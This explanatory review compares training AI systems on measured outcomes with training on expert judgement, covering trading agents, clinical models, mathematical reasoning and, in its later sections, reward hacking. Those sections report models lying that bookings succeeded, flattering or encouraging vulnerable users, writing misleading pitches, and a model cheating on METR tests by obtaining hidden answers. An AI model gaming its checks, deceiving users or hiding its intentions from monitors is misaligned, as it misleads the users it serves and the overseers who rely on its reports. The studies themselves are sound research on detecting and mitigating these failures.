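*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu et al., 2026) reports on a paper account, which trades with imaginary money at real prices. From 11 March to 28 August 2026 the account gained 34.5%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The system's language models had no part in this gain. Deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules that take over when a model gives no usable answer, ran the account for the entire period. They bought the ten or so stocks that had recently risen the most.

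The account also took much more risk. It fell as much as 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the index fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower. Before interest costs, an investor willing to accept that much volatility could have earned more by borrowing to buy more of the index fund. Most of the account's lead came from a rising market in spring, and it lost much of that gain in the summer.

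Jia and colleagues also simulated how the system would have done with its language models switched on. These versions gained between 55.5% and 58.7%, but the simulation was unreliable. Over the dates covered by both, its return was 25.8 percentage points higher than that of the actual paper-trading account, a gap larger than the account's lead over the index. Letting a language model decide how much cash to hold gave about the same result as always holding 5% in cash.

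Live contests between models are usually shorter still. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a two-month contest in which one agent reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares. That gives a t-statistic of 2.6, about what the luckiest of 100 unskilled traders would achieve, and the contest included several agents and assets, which made a high result by chance more likely. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days. If none of them had any skill and their results were independent, there would still be a 38% chance that at least one had a t-statistic above 2.

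More agents don't necessarily provide more evidence. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded users' real money for 21 days. They all ran on the same language model and chose among the same 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that usually began as jokes), so their results depended on much of the same luck.

| Trading record | Length | Ratio needed for t = 2 |
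|---|---|---|
| *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* | 21 days | 8.3 |
| *When Agents Trade* | Two months | 4.9 |
| *LiveTradeBench* | 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | Five and a half months | 2.9 |

These contests mostly compare general language models, so they provide little evidence about training on returns. They do suggest that financial knowledge isn't enough to trade profitably. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began in November 2025, in which each model started with $10,000 of simulated money and could trade US shares every hour. Models that could explain financial concepts well often missed important events and failed to make profitable trades.

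### Returns compared with human labels

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model on returns and another on analysts' judgements of the same shares, although Cotra proposed a similar experiment in 2021. Whether returns would produce the better investor is therefore still unknown.

The nearest comparison is *FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026), which trained a model to label news articles about companies as positive, negative or neutral. The model earned the full reward for "positive" if the company's share price rose that day and beat the S&P 500 by more than half a percentage point. The paper compared it with the same team's earlier model, FinDPO, which had the same base model but learned from human labels. The test used each model's ratings to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against for one day at a time, from January 2019 to June 2021.

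| Training signal | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Correlation between ratings and next-day returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (FinDPO) | 45.0% | 1.12 | 0.053 |
| Returns up to 2018 | 91.5% | 1.97 | 0.061 |
| Returns, with retraining every six months | 125.7% | 2.41 | 0.065 |

This is encouraging for training on returns, and retraining is a practical way to keep up with changing markets because it needs no new human labels. But people had labelled the tone of the text, which can be positive even when a company's shares are overpriced, so their labels are different from an analyst's opinion on whether a share is worth buying.

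The difference in Sharpe ratios could also be luck. Over two and a half years, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.63. If the two portfolios' returns were uncorrelated, the gap of 0.85 would be roughly one standard error. It would reach two standard errors only if their correlation were about 0.8 or higher. The base model, Llama 3, came out in 2024, so its training data may have included how some of these companies had fared.

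Trading costs could also change these results, since the reported returns don't include them. Jia and colleagues assume a cost of 0.05% per trade in their simulations. At that rate, replacing the whole portfolio every day would cost about 50 percentage points a year, which would cut the return-trained model's gain to about 41% and leave FinDPO with a loss.

Iacovides and colleagues chose same-day returns because the next day's were too noisy. The correlation between an article's tone and the share's performance against the index was about 0.4 on the day of publication, but only 0.03 a day later. Some of the articles probably reported price changes that had already happened, so the model may have learned partly to recognise past changes rather than predict new ones.

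In *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, Darmanin and Vella (2025) trained a trading agent on the returns of six technology shares, then gave a second version monthly advice from a language model. The advice raised the average Sharpe ratio from 0.64 to 1.10. Ten reviewers, five of them senior finance professionals, rated the reasoning behind the advice 2.7 out of 3 on average, but their ratings were not used as a reward. On Microsoft shares, however, following the advice alone produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.50, about half that of the agent trained only on returns. Darmanin and Vella chose this version of the advice from five candidates because it did best between 2018 and 2020, and they tested the guided agent on the same years, so some of the guided agent's advantage may be luck.

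## Which signal did better when both were tried on the same task?

Researchers have compared the two signals more directly in fields other than investing. Psychologists began doing this decades before language models existed. They used simple formulas and a few numbers about each case, which makes it easy to see where each signal went wrong.

### Formulas fitted to judges and to outcomes

A linear model multiplies each of several measurements by a weight and adds up the products. Researchers can choose the weights that best reproduce an expert's judgements or the weights that best predict actual outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares both kinds of formula with the judges themselves. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The last column shows how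 the outcome-fitted formula did on cases that weren't used to fit it.

| What they predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
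| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formula fitted to outcomes beat the formula fitted to judges every time. The judges' results are averages, but even the best of the 29 clinicians in the first row did no better than the outcome-fitted formula.

An equation in *Determinants of linear judgment* helps to explain the gap. If we leave out a term for anything the formulas fail to capture, a judge's accuracy is

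accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Re is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula. Rs is how consistently the judge follows their own rule, and G is how closely that rule matches the best formula. A formula fitted to the judge's decisions is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is G × Re. A formula fitted to enough outcomes reaches an accuracy of Re.

Dividing Dawes's figures gives rough values for each part. The clinicians' consistency was about 0.28/0.31, or 0.90, but their match with the best rule was about 0.31/0.46, or 0.67. A formula that copied them therefore removed little error, and most of the improvement had to come from fitting the formula to outcomes instead. The Illinois students' consistency was only about 0.66, so a formula that copied them did much better than they did.

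Equal weights beat the formula fitted to outcomes in three of the four rows. Researchers using equal weights put all the measurements on the same scale, give each a plus or minus sign according to whether it should raise or lower the prediction, and add them up. Dawes says that fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per measurement before they do better than equal ones on new cases. The psychiatric study had 78 cases per measurement (861 patients and 11 measurements), while the study of grades had nine (90 students and 10 measurements).

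For each task, Dawes and Corrigan also tried 10,000 formulas whose weights had the right signs but random sizes. On average, these did about as well as the formulas fitted to judges. The judges' opinions about how much each measurement mattered therefore added almost nothing. The formulas did benefit from human knowledge of which measurements to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

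Einhorn found the same contrast within one group of doctors, who examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long they had lived. But the features the doctors had recorded predicted survival when a formula combined them. A developer who trained a system only on the overall ratings would have discarded the useful part of the doctors' expertise.

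Loan officers came closer to matching the formulas. Libby asked 43 of them to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, when half of the firms had done so. The officers were right about 74% of firms on average, and formulas fitted to their judgements were right about 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the formulas then beat the officer they imitated. In other studies of the same task, formulas fitted to actual bankruptcies were right about 78% of the time. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, reached 80%, though Dawes chose it already knowing the results. The difference between 72% and 80% is about five firms.

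Some of Dawes's "outcomes" are also judgements. The last row of the table measures success by teachers' opinions of the students, and the first row uses a later diagnosis based on fuller information. These two comparisons show that fitting a formula to better-informed judgements beats fitting it to less-informed ones, so they are weaker evidence about fitting to measured results than the comparisons that use grades and bankruptcies.

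### X-rays, biopsies and patients' own reports

Modern networks can work directly from an image, without a doctor choosing what to measure. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses a 2021 knee-pain experiment by Pierson and colleagues as a case study. Radiologists normally use an X-ray to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade misses.

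The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 images from 2,877 patients. They then compared its predictions with the radiologists' grades on 1,295 other patients.

| What each measure accounted for | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain between knees | 10% | 16% |
| Difference in pain between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
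| Difference by income | 16% | 32% |
| Difference by education | 8% | 30% |

The network used only X-rays, so much of the unexplained pain seems to come from something visible in the knee. To check that it hadn't simply learned to recognise a patient's race, the researchers compared patients of the same race, income and education, and its score still predicted pain. The standard features that radiologists look for didn't fully explain its predictions either. The radiologists' grade added no detectable information about pain beyond the network's score.

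This is the clearest example in medicine of a system using a measured result to learn what the expert scale leaves out. But the test favoured the network, because it was trained to predict pain while the radiologists were grading damage. The researchers converted each grade into the pain score that best fitted it, which removes only part of this advantage. The radiologists might have done better if they had been judging how painful each knee was.

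The network was trained to predict pain, but also to predict the radiologists' labels for the grade and 18 other features, to guide it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The experiment therefore compared outcomes plus expert labels with expert labels alone.

The network's advantage over the radiologists' grade depended on whose outcomes it learned from. A version trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grade did, while versions trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much on average.

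Cancer researchers have tested whether an outcome-trained system adds anything to an expert's grade. According to *Harnessing machine learning to predict prostate cancer survival*, Pinckaers and colleagues trained a network on tissue removed in prostate surgery, using data on whether and how quickly the cancer came back. They compared patients whose cancer returned with patients whose cancer didn't but who had the same Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tissue looks. Each one-unit rise in the network's score multiplied the odds of recurrence by 3.32 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 6.77), and a second hospital's data gave a similar result. The network must therefore have found information that the Gleason score doesn't contain. The experiment doesn't show which measure is better on its own, because matching patients by Gleason score removes the pathologist's contribution.

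A comparison between a model and people can also depend on which mistakes matter more. *Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT* describes a test of a model on 70 patients, 14 of whom had inhaled an object that is hard to see on a scan. Doctors had confirmed those 14 cases by looking into the airways. The model found ten of them and raised three false alarms. Three experienced radiologists, working to a consensus, found five and raised no false alarms. The model made seven mistakes and the radiologists nine, so a hospital's choice depends on whether it is worse to miss an object or to examine a healthy patient. The result doesn't show whether training on radiologists' labels would have produced a worse model.

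A fair test of training signals would change only the labels. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such a test for the related question of whether an AI judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels. Both models would start from the same base model and use the same cases, number of labels, training method and computing power. Researchers would decide in advance how much worse the AI judge's labels could be before they counted as a failure, and would measure the results independently of the judge. None of the clinical models the paper reviews had gone through a prospective comparison of this kind. The same design would work for comparing clinicians' labels with patient outcomes, but the knee and prostate studies fall well short of it.

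### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

A system trained on outcomes can learn the wrong thing if the records measure something other than what its developers care about. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that helped allocate health resources. Using health costs as its target could disadvantage Black patients.

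Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one finds it harder to see a doctor, so the health system spends $3,000 on her and $6,000 on the other. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will score the second patient as twice as needy. More data would only reinforce those scores. This is the constant error m from the comparison with analysts, except that here it affects one group of people. Obermeyer and colleagues addressed it by choosing a target closer to the need for care, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has.

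It takes human judgement to decide that cost is a poor measure of illness. The problem doesn't show up in cost records, because the algorithm predicts costs accurately. The knee researchers avoided this problem by using patients' own reports of pain, but two people with the same knee condition may describe their pain differently.

An answer key can be wrong even when each question has a single correct answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a test of medical calculations. The researchers recomputed the answer key and trained two copies of the same small language model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones, and tested both on 50 cases that physicians had answered.

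| Answers used for the reward | Accuracy before training | Average accuracy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 38.4% |
| Recomputed | 28% | 51.9% |

The difference is about seven of the 50 cases, so its exact size is uncertain. It still shows how much an automatic reward can depend on the people who prepared the answer key. Both copies learned from final answers, and physicians used their judgement to decide which answers were right.

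### When the outcome is missing

Some outcomes are missing because of someone's decision. A judge deciding bail must guess whether a defendant, if released, would commit a crime or fail to return to court. The records show this only for defendants who went free. If the judge jailed everyone who seemed dangerous, a model trained on the released defendants learns from an unusually safe group.

Suppose judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to court, and the records don't mention parents. Those released will mostly have behaved well, so a model may predict that young defendants are safe in general and recommend releasing even those whose parents stayed away.

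Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail compared a model with judges by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so two judges see similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 80 out of 100 and the strict one releases 60. The later behaviour of the lenient judge's 80 is on record, so researchers can have the model choose 20 of them to jail and compare the remaining 60 with the 60 the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 60 got into trouble, the model made better choices than the strict judge at the same rate of release. The method can't test whether the model would be right to release any of the 20 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

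Doctors create a similar gap when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared those decisions with a model's risk predictions. For untested patients, they checked whether serious heart problems followed. This later evidence is less precise than a test result, but it can identify high-risk patients whom doctors wrongly sent home.

Sometimes the missing outcome can never be observed. If doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient because they expect no recovery, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. A model trained to treat the death as proof that the case was hopeless learns to repeat the doctors' pessimism.

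*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses both signals to train models that predict neurological recovery. The models learn from a patient's outcome when it is known, and otherwise from the average of experts' estimates of the chance of recovery. One setting controls how closely the models follow the experts, and the comparison includes a model trained only on the known outcomes.

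The researchers check predictions for the known cases against what happened. They can check predictions for the uncertain cases only against the experts' average, which was also the training target. Each patient's prediction comes from a model that hadn't trained on that patient, so memorising the answers wouldn't help. But a model that has learned the experts' shared mistakes will still agree with them about new patients. Agreement shows that the model has learned the experts' opinion, but the researchers have no data to test whether that opinion is correct.

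The same gap can make an AI system look more accurate than it is. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* reports on a system that sometimes gave a cancer a more serious grade than it had originally received. In 28 of the 29 upgraded patients who then had surgery, the removed tissue confirmed the more aggressive form. That is impressive, but the figure leaves out upgraded patients who did not have surgery, and surgeons may have operated mainly on patients with other worrying signs.

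Dawes's Oregon study has this problem too, in a form that is unfair to the experts. It measured the admissions committee's accuracy using only students the committee had admitted, so the data couldn't show any skill the committee had at rejecting weak applicants. Only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings. The committee's correlation of 0.19 probably understates how well it judged the full pool.

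### Steps or final answers in mathematics

In mathematics, results are always available and a person can reliably check each step, so neither signal has an obvious disadvantage. Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school word problems in 2022. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as supervising the steps, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps, either from people or from a model that imitated their feedback.

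OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports a larger difference on competition problems. The experiment, by Lightman and colleagues, trained two kinds of reward model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how the labels differed:

- For final-answer supervision, a program checked the answer to each solution, and the reward model learned to predict whether the answer was right.
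- For process supervision, a person checked each step, and the reward model learned to predict the person's verdicts.

A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Its lead grew with the number of solutions, probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that a weak reward model scores highly.

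Human judgement therefore did better, even though the test counted only final answers. A solution can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. A final-answer label marks all of that reasoning as good, but a person who checks the steps can see both mistakes. In the analyst example, this corresponds to the experts' shared error b being close to zero, so training on outcomes had very little error to correct, while the step labels gave far more information about each solution. OpenAI cautioned that it was unknown whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

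Later reasoning models mostly learned from final answers instead of step labels. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, made its large gains in mathematics with an accuracy reward that checked only final answers. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because Lightman and colleagues trained a judge to choose among finished solutions, whereas DeepSeek trained the model that writes them and had no matching version trained on human step labels. Once the correct answers are known, checking a final answer takes almost no effort, so developers can check millions of attempts, more than people could check step by step.

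Theory also gives some reason to expect final answers to be enough. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that data which covers the individual steps well is sufficient, even if most complete solutions never appear in it. This addresses the usual worry, which is that there are too many possible solutions for any dataset to include more than a tiny fraction of them. If a solution has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ complete solutions but only 200 combinations of a step and an option.

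In a simple case, each step adds a fixed amount to the final score. If two solutions differ only at step seven, comparing their scores shows what that step is worth, because the other steps cancel out. With enough varied solutions, a learner can work out the value of every step from the final scores.

According to the theorem, learning from final results needs more data than learning from step-by-step rewards by at most a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. If that factor grew with the square of the number of steps, a 100-step solution could need 10,000 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the data already covers the useful steps. In the two-step problems Chen and colleagues constructed, where learning from final scores was exponentially worse, the learner had to find informative situations for itself.

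Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. They also prove that when a program can check answers, or the model can continue from a half-finished solution, the right reward for each step can be worked out from final results. Suppose a model finishes a partial solution correctly in 40% of attempts, and in 70% of attempts after one more step. That step raised its chances by 30 percentage points, so it gets a positive reward without anyone having to read it.

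*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a practical version:

1. Train a scoring model on complete solutions, using only whether the final answer was right.
2. Apply it to partly finished solutions. Its score then estimates the chance of a correct answer from that point.
3. Calculate how much the score changes from one step to the next. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3, for example, is a drop of 63%.
4. Treat the first drop beyond a set threshold as the first mistake, and use the resulting step labels to train the model further.

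These labels are attached to individual steps, as in process supervision, but they are derived from outcomes. A step gets a good label if it helps this particular model reach the right answer, whether or not the step is valid. A lucky guess that usually works would therefore earn a good label, though a person would mark it as unjustified. One reason OpenAI gives for preferring human step labels is that training on final answers may reward reasoning that people wouldn't endorse.

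### When each signal won

Training on outcomes did better when there were many outcomes for each thing the system had to learn and the experts' rule was consistently wrong. The tasks involving psychiatric patients and knee X-rays met both conditions. Training on outcomes also helped when experts supplied the measurements and the system learned from outcomes how to combine them, as with the tissue samples from Hodgkin's patients.

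With only nine cases per measurement, human knowledge predicted students' grades better than past results did. But the winning method used people only to choose the measurements and decide whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Their overall judgements still did worse than a formula fitted to the few results available. Full expert judgement won most clearly in the 2023 mathematics experiment, where people could see each mistake and rarely misjudged it.

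When decisions prevent researchers from observing the outcomes, researchers need either some variation in those decisions, such as the differences between lenient and strict judges, or expert estimates that they can't fully check. They also need someone to notice when the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the one they care about.

An AI investment adviser that weighs dozens of measurements could easily be in the same position as the 90 students, because returns are correlated and so provide few independent results.

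## Do systems trained on measured results learn to game the measurement?

The algorithm that predicted health costs learned from a poor measure of illness, but it couldn't make that measure worse, because the patients' bills were already on file. A system that writes adverts or gives advice, however, affects the clicks, purchases and ratings that determine its reward. Training favours whatever raises those numbers, whether or not it helps the customer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured reward in ways its designers did not intend.

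### Why optimisation widens the gap

In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this, which Manheim and Garrabrant had identified:

- Regressional: the measure only partly reflects the goal, so the top scorer is usually also a lucky one.
- Extremal: the link holds in the usual range and breaks outside it. A longer answer may be more helpful up to a page, but a fifty-page answer is useless.
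- Causal: raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Satisfied customers stay, but a subscription that is hard to cancel keeps customers without satisfying them.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims manipulates the measure, as when a seller buys fake reviews.

The extremal kind can appear without warning. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad but gets an enormous score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. If developers pick the highest-scoring of ten outputs, there is a 1% chance that they pick one of these. If they pick from 5,000, the chance rises to 99.3%, even though the measure worked well when they picked from ten.

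El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on how common very large errors in the measure are. Further optimisation can be useless for the goal (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the strong form). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case. If extremely good work is more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores still mostly go to good work, and further optimisation remains useful.

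### Dividing effort between the product and the number

Suppose a system has nine hours to improve an online course, and its reward is the students' satisfaction score. Spending x hours on the lessons adds 12√x points of real quality, which the score reflects. The system can spend the other hours on gaming, for example by sending the survey only to happy students. Each of those hours adds k points to the score and nothing to the course, so

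score = 12√x + k(9 − x)

The score is highest when x = (6/k)², up to the limit of nine hours.

| Points per hour of gaming (k) | Hours spent on lessons | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 39 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 18 | 45 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 60 |

As gaming becomes easier, the score rises by two-thirds while the quality of the course falls by two-thirds. A developer who watched only the score would think training was going well. The system doesn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whichever mix of effort scores best.

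Gaming may become easier as models improve. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only once a model could predict what the evaluator would accept, and only above a certain scale.

### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. Training reinforced the version that the majority preferred. In the runs below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

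The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate above 50% | Misleading texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
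| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged harmful behaviour more often. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

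Misleading sales pitches increased by only three or four per 1,024 products, and Qwen's increase came with almost no gain in sales. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so greater success doesn't have to bring more deception. The clearest increase in deception was on social media, where Qwen's false posts nearly tripled.

The "sales" were also choices by simulated customers, who never paid or received a product. El and Zou showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the descriptions became more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that buyers would be satisfied with the products.

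### Rewards from real users

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model using real users' clicks. Meta first used old adverts that differed only in their text to train a reward model that predicts which text gets more clicks. It then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those given this model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained to imitate good adverts.

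This is a real commercial gain from training on outcomes. But clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues considered too rare to give a usable signal. An advert that people click on counts as a success even if they leave without buying. The researchers also had to penalise length because the model tended to write overlong adverts.

A second Meta experiment shows the side effects more clearly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded a chatbot for responses likely to receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The reward also included scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, giving hearts a small weight in the reward raised their number by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

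The chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When training optimised too strongly for hearts, it repeated affectionate closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained with the heart reward scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version without it, and helpfulness fell further when the reward had the larger weight. The heart reward also sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users rarely give them a heart.

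### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward bad behaviour. They trained models on ratings from simulated users in four settings. In one, the user asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

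In another setting, users described a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their profiles and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Behaviour learned in one setting often spread to others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

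The researchers designed the artificial users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real users would give it.

In a later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model can't tell users apart. They trained a model on simulated users' emotional reactions and varied the share of users who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

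Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in the training mix, and didn't rise when the mix had none. The trained models could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others, but they approved of both groups more readily.

Asking for honesty hardly helped, as approval of at-fault posters rose by 11 points among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who didn't. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it mostly flattered those who wanted flattery, much as in the 2024 experiment. Training on users' reactions can harm a vulnerable minority or lower the standard for everyone, depending on what information the model has about its users.

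### When passing the test stands in for doing the task

A system can't pass an automatic check through flattery, but it can pass one without doing the task properly, as the incomplete code tests showed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in small simulated worlds that track safety separately from the visible reward. Training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden safety score, and sometimes made that score worse.

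The same problem now affects attempts to measure what leading models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model sometimes obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the task as intended.

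| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the highest figure as nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

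OpenAI has also acknowledged the behaviour. Its system card, the document published with the model, reports cases of cheating on tasks and fabricating research results, as quoted by R&D World.

METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show which part of the training led to the cheating. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a developer who rewarded a model for every test it passed on these tasks would have reinforced any cheating that passed.

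### How well do the remedies work?

Developers can reward a fuller set of results. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, using Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. In simulated conversations, selecting replies that users would agree with raised predicted return visits almost as much as the best-balanced reward did. Signs of distress also fell, but users wrote shorter messages, so they were probably revealing less rather than feeling better. Selecting for long messages made users dwell on their problems.

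A reward that combined 26 signals avoided these effects in simulation. In a live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained on it raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. But when Zhu and colleagues optimised the same reward more strongly with reinforcement learning, replies doubled in length with little added content, and simulated users disengaged more often. Users can also return to a chatbot without recovering from depression. The company used return visits partly because repeated symptom surveys were impractical at that scale.

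Combining measures helps most when their flaws differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the loss from training on an imperfect reward depends on how its errors relate to the true reward, and uses this to explain why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. As with the analysts, combining reward models can't remove an error they all share.

A second remedy is to keep some measurements out of the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while a held-out measure falls, developers can stop training or go back to an earlier version. This works only if the held-out measure detects the damage. Standard flattery tests missed most of it in both experiments on user approval, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it by separately testing cases where the poster was at fault. A held-out measure also loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever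 model does best on it.

Penalties make gaming less rewarding. In the online course example, gaming is worth 6 points an hour. If inspectors catch a quarter of the gaming and cancel those points, it is still worth 4.5 points an hour on average, and the system spends only 1.8 hours on the lessons. If they also deduct 10 points for each hour they catch, gaming is worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2 points an hour, and the system spends all nine hours on the lessons. But if there were a subtler trick worth 4 points an hour that inspectors never noticed, the system would switch to it and cut its work on the lessons to 2.25 hours.

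Williams and colleagues saw such a switch in the booking experiment. When another model filtered out harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, helped little in the setting about harmful wishes but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

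Developers can also restrict how training changes the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limited the updates to directions seen in training runs without hacking. On mathematics problems, this delayed the model's use of shortcuts and preserved more of its real ability. The delay is useful if developers stop training before the shortcuts appear.

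The remaining option is to inspect the work itself, as METR did when it looked for cheating. Ought prefers process-based training, in which inspection would replace the outcome reward. The model would then be trained to get the inspector's approval, and Wen and colleagues showed in experiments that models can learn to get approval for wrong answers.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect gaming only if the reasoning is honest. In the 2024 experiments, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and that OpenAI chose not to train against the model's reasoning, since such training adds pressure to hide intentions. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

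### Results a system can influence, and results it can only predict

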